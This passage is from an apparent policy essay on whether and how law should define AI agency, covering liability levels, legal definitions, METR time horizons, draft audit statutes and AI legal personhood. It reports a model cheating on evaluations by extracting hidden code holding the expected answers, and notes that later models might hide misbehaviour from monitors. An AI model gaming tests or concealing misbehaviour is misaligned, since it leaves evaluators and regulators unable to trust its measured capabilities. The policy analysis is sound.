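Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach to liability for AI agents in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a report by the think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute. They sort agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and which tools and environments they can reach. They argue that as users lose control, more of the liability for harm should move to developers, who are better placed to prevent it.

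The report is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to shift away from users. In its summary, responsibility begins to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text, users are "in charge" at levels 1 to 3 and liability moves away from them at levels 4 and 5. A court would have to choose between these versions if a level 3 agent caused damage, though the difference may be modest because Soder and colleagues want liability to shift gradually.

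They also consider *strict liability*, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They think it might suit level 5 and possibly level 4, depending on safeguards such as requiring the user's approval for purchases. Lower levels probably wouldn't be dangerous enough to justify it.

The analogy with cars is looser than they suggest. They say British law allocates liability by levels of autonomy, but the 2024 Act has no levels, and officials apply a single test to each vehicle. They also describe manufacturers as directly liable for driving offences, whereas under the Act regulators sanction the responsible company.

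Most importantly, no official authorizes AI agents before people use them. Soder and colleagues therefore conclude that users must take more care in choosing an agent than the occupant of an authorized car would. They also warn that if liability fell whenever the user had less control, somebody could deploy the most autonomous agent available and expect to escape responsibility for the damage. They want neither users nor developers to be "fully off the hook". That seems sensible for agents, but it gives up the simplest feature of the British scheme, the clear immunity of a user-in-charge.

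They expect their levels to encourage developers to build in approval steps and emergency controls, because agents with less autonomy would carry less liability. This would help if users reviewed what they approved. They concede that measuring an agent's level is an open research problem, because the level depends on the agent's capabilities, its tools, the limits on its use and how people interact with it.

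### Two ways of grading agents

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
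| 4 | Approver | Approves important steps and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

Under this scheme, autonomy is a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent is at level 1 if it acts only when the user directs it, and a weak agent can be at level 5 if nobody has to approve its actions. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level at which an agent may operate.

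*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles each system on four dimensions. Only its autonomy scale measures roughly the same thing as Feng's scale.

Two assessors would probably agree more often about Feng's levels if they were judging a product's design. They can check whether an agent waits for approval before it pays a bill. Levels 2 and 3 are harder to separate, because an agent that asks many questions can look like one that shares the planning. Many products also let users adjust the agent's autonomy, so an agent may not have a single level.

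Assessors would agree less often if they were judging how people use the product. Suppose an agent asks for approval forty times a day and its user clicks "yes" without reading. An assessor who reads the manual puts the agent at level 4, while one who watches the user might put it at level 5. A law that shifted liability between those levels would have to specify which assessment counts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme requires assessors to interpret words of degree. They must decide, for instance, whether a system's power over its environment is limited or intermediate, and reasonable people with the same facts can disagree about that. The profile preserves more information than Feng's single level, but it requires more judgments on which assessors can differ. Nobody seems to have tested either scheme by having independent assessors rate the same agents and comparing their answers.

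### Legal definitions in 2026

Governments have begun to describe AI agents without making "agent" a trigger for separate duties. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the European Commission's advice that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and will "constitute an AI system", usually because it has some form of interface. Agents therefore come under the existing categories.

In January 2026, Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organizations that use agents. It describes agents as systems that can reason and take actions to complete tasks for their users. It advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to identify when a person must approve its actions. An organization can follow this advice without deciding exactly when its software becomes an agent.

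The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover developers based on their compute and revenue. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions autonomy in its definition of the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for. One such risk is that a model, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", commits a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The harm must also reach a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. "Meaningful" is vague, but its borderline cases matter less because the word doesn't determine which developers the law covers.

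Another Californian law, AB 316, takes the opposite approach to the British immunity for drivers. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, it bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation or foreseeability in other ways. A court doesn't need to decide how autonomous the system was, since no degree of autonomy provides the defence.

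These instruments and proposals can depend on the underlying system, on what its owner permits it to do, or on the people who supervise it:

| Instrument or proposal | Main trigger | Where the trigger lies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: AI system | Inference and some independence from manual control | The system |
| AI Act: high-risk system | Intended use | Mostly outside all three |
| AI Act: systemic risk below the compute threshold | Capabilities and reach, including autonomy and tools | The model, and partly its permissions |
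| Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and legal travel that nobody monitors | The vehicle, its permitted conditions and supervision |
| SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct | Serious conduct without meaningful oversight | Supervision and the model's conduct |
| Soder and colleagues | Generality, control and access to tools | All three |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Supervision |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four-part profile (no legal trigger) | The system and its permissions |

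Suppose the owner of the trading program used to approve every order but no longer does. The program would move up at least one level on Feng's scale, and its developer might take on more liability under Soder and colleagues' proposal. The program's status under the AI Act would stay the same. If the owner instead keeps approving orders but connects the program to an account with a hundred times as much money, the program stays at the same level on Feng's scale, although one bad order could do far more damage.

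An official can test a model and read its permissions before anyone uses the program, but can't fully assess supervision in advance, because it depends partly on what the owner does later. The owner may read every order carefully in the first week and be approving them all unread by the tenth week.

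## Whether the defence of arbitrary lines carries over to agency

A voting age of 18 and a drink-driving limit of 0.08 are defensible even though each could have been slightly different. But their defence depends on facts about age and alcohol, such as how easily officials can measure them, and agency may not have the same advantages.

### Seven conditions

The legal examples suggest that a line whose exact position is arbitrary is defensible to the extent that it meets these conditions:

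- Some cases clearly call for the legal consequence, and others clearly don't.
- The cases have an order, at least near the line.
- Officials can measure where a case falls, and they know roughly how large the error is.
- The measured quantity has a known relation to the harm or capacity that concerns lawmakers.
- The consequence needs a line, because it doesn't come in degrees or because a gradual version would work worse.
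- Some authority can revise the line when the evidence changes.
- People can't cheaply drop below the line while the harm remains.

If there are no clear cases, or if the measured quantity is unrelated to the harm, there is no reason for the arbitrary line, however precisely officials apply it. The other conditions mostly affect how well a line works once there is a reason for it, and few real lines meet all seven.

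| Condition | Voting age of 18 | Alcohol limit of 0.08 | Compute line of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known error | Almost no error | Small error | No standard method |
| Relation to harm or capacity | Loose | Estimated in crash studies | Crude |
| Need for a line | Yes | Partly, since fines could rise with alcohol | Partly |
| Revision | New statute | New statute | By the Commission |
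| Hard to evade | Yes | Yes | No, a small cut in training data can be enough |

The alcohol limit does best. A driver can get below it only by drinking less, which is what the law wants her to do.

### Clear cases, order and the need for a line

A program that runs a firm's purchasing unsupervised for a week plausibly needs an audit and a pocket calculator doesn't, but they differ in their access to money as well as in agency. A chess engine that plays itself for a week pursues a goal and plans ahead without anyone's approval, yet nobody wants its developer to pay for an audit. So differences in agency provide clear cases for applying an audit duty only among systems that can do some damage.

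Systems can be ranked on each dimension of agency separately, but once a legislature combines the dimensions, changing their weights can reverse the ranking of two systems. Katz and Sandroni observe that the indices social scientists build for things like inequality and power usually disappoint, though they aren't useless. An agency index would probably be no better.

The argument that the law needs a line applies as well to agency as to age, at least where the duty is all-or-nothing, as with registration. The case for a sudden jump is weaker for audits, which can be more or less extensive.

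### A cutoff at 24 hours

The best-known measure that a legislature could borrow is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models. METR gives a model software tasks and measures the length of each by how long it takes a skilled person. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and its 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can run. A model with an 11-hour horizon might take a few minutes to do work that takes a person 11 hours.

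The time horizon is therefore closest to Dung's planning dimension. It doesn't indicate who supervises a system or what the system may do. Still, agents worry people in large part because they can complete long tasks, so suppose a statute required audits for any model with a horizon of at least 24 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended on how the evaluators scored such attempts:

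| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Audit at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

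The 24-hour cutoff would have exempted the model or covered it depending on a scoring rule that the legislators might never have discussed. Choosing a rule in advance would not have settled the matter either, since both intervals include 24 hours. If we treat each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true horizon is above 24 hours is about one in six when cheating counts as failure, and about 19 in 20 when the evaluators discard the attempts. (These figures are rough, because the midpoints of the two curves, about 14 and 385 hours, are higher than METR's own estimates.)

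The standard rule makes sense for measuring what a model can do honestly. As a legal rule, however, it could let a model's misbehaviour help its developer avoid an audit, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower score. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which gives whoever writes them some influence over the score.

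Besides cheating, another source of error is that the method treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 11.3 hours could then become anything from about 5 to 26 hours. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend across models is therefore better established than any one model's score, but a statute has to be applied to one model at a time.

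The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slight improvement could carry a model past a legal line at 10 minutes. The relationship looks steadier for longer tasks, but the data included few of them. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

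The organization added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A high score on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore reveal little about a system's judgment.

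Results from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On these figures, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is below four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring model training, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. The comparison with 11.3 hours is rough, because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate. But it gives some support to Naam's objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that extrapolating from METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that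 AI can do.

Time horizons can still separate very different systems. An error by a factor of 2.3, or even 8, wouldn't lead anyone to mistake a model that manages five-minute tasks for one that manages ten-hour tasks. A 24-hour cutoff would work reasonably well if every model were far from it. Lawmakers could also write a rule for close results, as the US Supreme Court did for intelligence tests in *Hall v. Florida*, though the error in those tests was much better understood.

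Rapid progress would bring new models close to the line every few months. Horizons have doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. At that rate, the leading models would reach a cutoff set at eight times the current best horizon after a year, and ordinary ones would soon follow. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, also spans a factor of eight, so the uncertainty about that model is as large as a year of progress. An authority would have to revise such a line far more often than governments have revised alcohol limits.

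The law would also need evaluators with firmer rights than they have now. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warns against treating its evaluation as formal oversight. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access, and did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. A statute could give evaluators access and the power to report their results, so this problem is easier to fix than the scoring.

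### From agency to damage

The roadside studies estimated how much the risk from drivers rises with each step along the scale, but nobody has done this for AI agents. More agency might not mean more damage. The improved version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent did better than the first at the company's own office but lost money at the Wall Street Journal. It had the same agency in both offices but dealt with different people.

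Researchers could adapt the method used to study drink-driving. They would match each agent that caused a loss with two similar agents that had caused none and were working in the same industry in the same week. For every agent, they would record its tools, its spending limit and the time between human checks. If the risk of loss rose steadily with the time between checks, a legislature would have evidence for a range of cutoffs. The study would need a register of incidents and a way to sample ordinary agents, which would be harder than stopping drivers at the roadside.

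For now, the best argument is a simple one about how losses accumulate. Suppose that an agent has started to lose money and that nobody will notice until the next check. Then

loss before the check ≤ the smaller of (spending limit) and (loss per hour × hours between checks)

An agent that loses $5 an hour loses at most $120 between daily checks and $840 between weekly ones. The loss rises smoothly with the time between checks, as the error-cost model requires, so a slightly misplaced cutoff does little harm. The calculation leaves out planning, goals and acting for reasons, as well as any damage that isn't financial.

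### One duty, three triggers

A draft statute might require the developer of any covered system to register it, keep a log of its actions and pay for a yearly audit. Suppose a small firm has used another company's model to build an agent that runs a snack kiosk in an office. The agent chooses the stock, sets prices and can spend up to $2,000 a month on a company card, while people fill the shelves. The office manager reads a summary every Monday, and the agent needs her approval for any order above $200.

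The first draft covers systems that score at least 25 out of 50 on Dung's five dimensions. An assessor gives the kiosk agent 6 for goal-directedness, 8 for autonomy, 5 for efficacy, 4 for planning and 1 for intentionality, which adds up to 24. A second assessor gives it 5 for planning, because it builds up stock before holidays, and so the developer has to pay. (The scores are invented.)

Odd behaviour makes the scoring harder. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude, while running Anthropic's vending machine, offered to deliver products in person in a blue blazer and red tie. When staff told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. An assessor could take this as evidence that Claude had beliefs and reasons or as evidence that it lacked them, but neither reading helps predict how much money the office will lose.

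One advantage of the score is that it could cover dangers nobody listed, such as a system with no card that is very good at persuading the manager to spend. But the kiosk's developer could lower the score without making the office any safer, by having the agent ask a needless question every hour.

The second draft uses observable features. It covers a system if the developer's settings allow it to do all of the following:

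- use tools that change something outside the developer's own computers, such as by placing orders
- work for more than 24 hours without a person's approval
- spend more than $1,000 a month without approval for each payment

The kiosk agent meets all three. It places orders with suppliers, can go from one Monday to the next without approval, and can spend its whole $2,000 in orders of under $200. An official can confirm this from the settings and logs without deciding how much of an agent the system is.

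Some ways of avoiding this version would be welcome. If the developer lowers the spending limit to $1,000, the audit duty no longer applies, but the possible loss is halved. Other ways would leave the harm in place, such as adding a daily "approve" button that the manager presses without reading, or splitting the job between two agents that can spend $1,000 each. Drafters can deal with the split by adding together the limits of all the agents that one customer uses, but they can't easily make the manager read before approving.

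This version mostly replaces agency with other criteria. Tool access and spending power are related to efficacy, and hours without approval to autonomy, but nothing in the list measures planning, goal-directedness or intentionality. A script that reorders crisps whenever fewer than ten packets are left could meet all three tests, although it is no more an agent than a thermostat is. An advisory model that writes detailed ten-year plans would meet none. Both results are right if the purpose is to detect unsupervised spending, because a faulty script can also empty the account, but wrong if the purpose is to regulate agents as such. The statute would be easier to defend if its title referred to unsupervised systems instead of agents.

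The third draft covers AI systems by place of use, namely lending, hiring or the supply of medicines. Selling snacks is not on the list, so the kiosk agent is exempt. If a hospital installs the same software to stock a medicine cabinet, the duty applies. Small improvements in the agent never move it across this line. Borderline cases are instead about whether a use is on the list, for example when the office kiosk starts to sell painkillers. The drawback is that the office could raise the card's limit to $200,000 without bringing the agent under the statute.

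For a duty meant to prevent unnoticed losses, the observable features work best. Officials can check them easily, and there is at least a simple argument connecting them to the damage. Whether 24 hours and $1,000 are in the right range depends on the kind of evidence the matched study would provide.

### Regulating by capability, company or use

Many people would rather leave agency out of the law. Those who favour regulating by capability can point out that permissions change too easily. The office can raise a spending limit in a minute, but it can't make a weak model able to attack a bank's computers. METR supports part of this view. It thinks models' limited capability currently does more to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control than their *alignment*, or how far their behaviour fits their developers' intentions.

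Capability tests can also be useful when they are imprecise, because a crude measurement is good enough for a model that is clearly below the line. METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. But capability rules suit dangers that only a few models could cause. They would do little about the kiosk, where the loss depends on the card.

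A law that regulates companies doesn't have to classify their systems. It can require a developer to monitor its models, report incidents and admit outside evaluators, whatever models it has. METR took some reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's monitoring and its willingness to share incidents. It also warned that a later model might merely have become better at hiding misbehaviour, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. The need for that access is a good reason to regulate the company as well as the model.

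A company test still needs a cutoff, such as the $500 million in revenue used by three American states, which is only loosely related to danger. Several companies may also share control of one agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, and think rules that rely on providers to disclose information don't solve it. In the kiosk example, one company trained the model, another built the agent, and the office sets the limits and reads the summaries. A law that covered only large model developers would not cover the agent's builder or the office, which decide how much the agent can spend.

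Supporters of regulation by use can reply that the damage occurs where people use the system, and that existing regulators know those settings. A pharmacy inspector, for example, understands what a mistaken medicine order can do. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise once agents are in use. Use is a weaker guide for general-purpose agents, since the customer may choose the task after the developer has finished building the agent.

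All three approaches can work without a definition of "agent", and for the gravest dangers and the most sensitive uses they probably should. But they can miss cases where nobody would notice a mistake in time. A legislature could add a limit on unsupervised hours or spending to any of them without claiming to have found where agency begins.

### Legal agents and "real" agents

So far the duties have fallen on people and companies. A legislature could instead make an AI system itself legally responsible, as it does with corporations. One objection is that such systems aren't real agents, because they lack consciousness, free will or the ability to act for reasons. The legal scholar Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, rejects this argument in roughly four steps:

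1. Law is a social construct, so it can technically treat anything as an agent. Medieval courts tried animals, and modern law has given legal personality to ships and rivers.
2. An opponent can reply that law *should* recognize only real agents. This assumes that humans really are agents in the way they feel themselves to be.
3. Psychology and neuroscience give reasons to doubt that feeling.
4. So the claim that AI systems aren't real agents is not enough to settle who should be responsible. Opponents need an argument about what the law should achieve.

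Her evidence for step 3 includes a 2005 study in which people compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. People preferred the man whether he was the streetwise candidate or the educated one, and thought they were judging by qualifications. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain determined which finger people moved, yet they reported having chosen it themselves.

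Step 1 seems correct, but it gives a legislature no reason to put the cutoff in any particular place. Parliament could make every computer weighing at least 4.137 kilograms a legal agent, and that would still be a silly law. The freedom to construct legal agency means only that a cutoff need not match a hidden boundary in nature.

One of Waltermann's examples suggests that legal agency should depend on something outside the law. She notes that until 1957, married women in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent. An obvious criticism of that rule is that these women were able to manage their own affairs. Waltermann could reply that the rule was wrong because it denied them equality and control over their lives, which is an argument about the law's aims. But the rule was surely so insulting partly because the women had the capacity that the law denied them.

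Step 3 is weaker than the paper's summary implies. According to the summary, there is no such thing as real agency, but according to the main text, the evidence doesn't prove the ordinary view mistaken. People often misjudge why they acted, but that doesn't make a person the same as a thermostat. The evidence is also compatible with Dung's minimal goal-directedness, because that consists of objective patterns of behaviour and doesn't require the system to know its own motives. A legislature can accept that this modest kind of agency is real and still deny that it should determine who pays.

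Waltermann's conclusion in step 4 is more defensible than her argument for it. Even if AI systems were real agents, lawmakers would still have to decide whether holding them responsible would help anyone. She mentions one argument that addresses this question, from the legal theorists Brozek and Jakubiec, who think rules holding AI systems responsible would be too far from ordinary life to work in practice. Waltermann suspects they could work, but nobody has tested this.

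Another worry is that companies would avoid responsibility by blaming their AI systems. Waltermann answers that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same damage and let the victim claim the full amount from any of them. If lawmakers apply this rule, it removes the worry, but it also makes the AI system's own responsibility less useful. In her example from German contract law, a software agent breaches a contract but can't be liable, and its operator avoids liability by showing that he broke no obligation himself. Making the software liable would help the other party only if the software had money or insurance. Making the operator pay would compensate the other party without anyone having to decide whether the software is an agent.

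### When the mistake falls on the system

Protecting an AI system for its own sake differs from making it responsible. A law that wrongly exempts the kiosk's developer from audits may cost the office money, while a law that wrongly denies protection to a system with interests of its own harms the system itself. Nobody knows whether any current system has such interests, but the possibility changes which parts of the legal defence still apply.

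Waltermann's argument is about responsibility and does not extend easily to protection. A legislature can largely settle who pays for a broken contract by passing a law, but whether something suffers or can be harmed does not depend on the law. A legal category that ignores these facts when determining protection can therefore wrong someone.

The reply to the competent 17-year-old, that she will get the vote within a year like everyone else, also fails here because an excluded AI system won't gain rights by waiting. Amending the law later would not help a system that its owner had already deleted, if deletion harmed it. The error-cost model is reassuring only if interests increase gradually around the cutoff. If the capacity to suffer appears abruptly, a line placed slightly too high could exclude beings with a great deal at stake.

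Agency is, in any case, a doubtful guide to who deserves protection. Dung suggests only tentatively that agency might help to explain the moral status of non-human beings. His definition doesn't require consciousness, so a system could plan and act for reasons, in his sense, without feeling anything. A newborn baby plans nothing and a person with locked-in syndrome can hardly act on the world, yet both have full legal protection. A cutoff on an agency score would wrongly exclude the baby, which is a good reason not to rely on it for unfamiliar minds.

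Protecting too many systems also has drawbacks. A company might claim protected status for a product to stop a regulator from switching it off, and one program can be copied thousands of times. These risks favour starting with cheap protections, such as storing a copy of a system before deleting it, and demanding much stronger evidence before granting rights that could override human safety. Drafters of an audit law can avoid prejudging these questions by stating that their definition applies only to audits.
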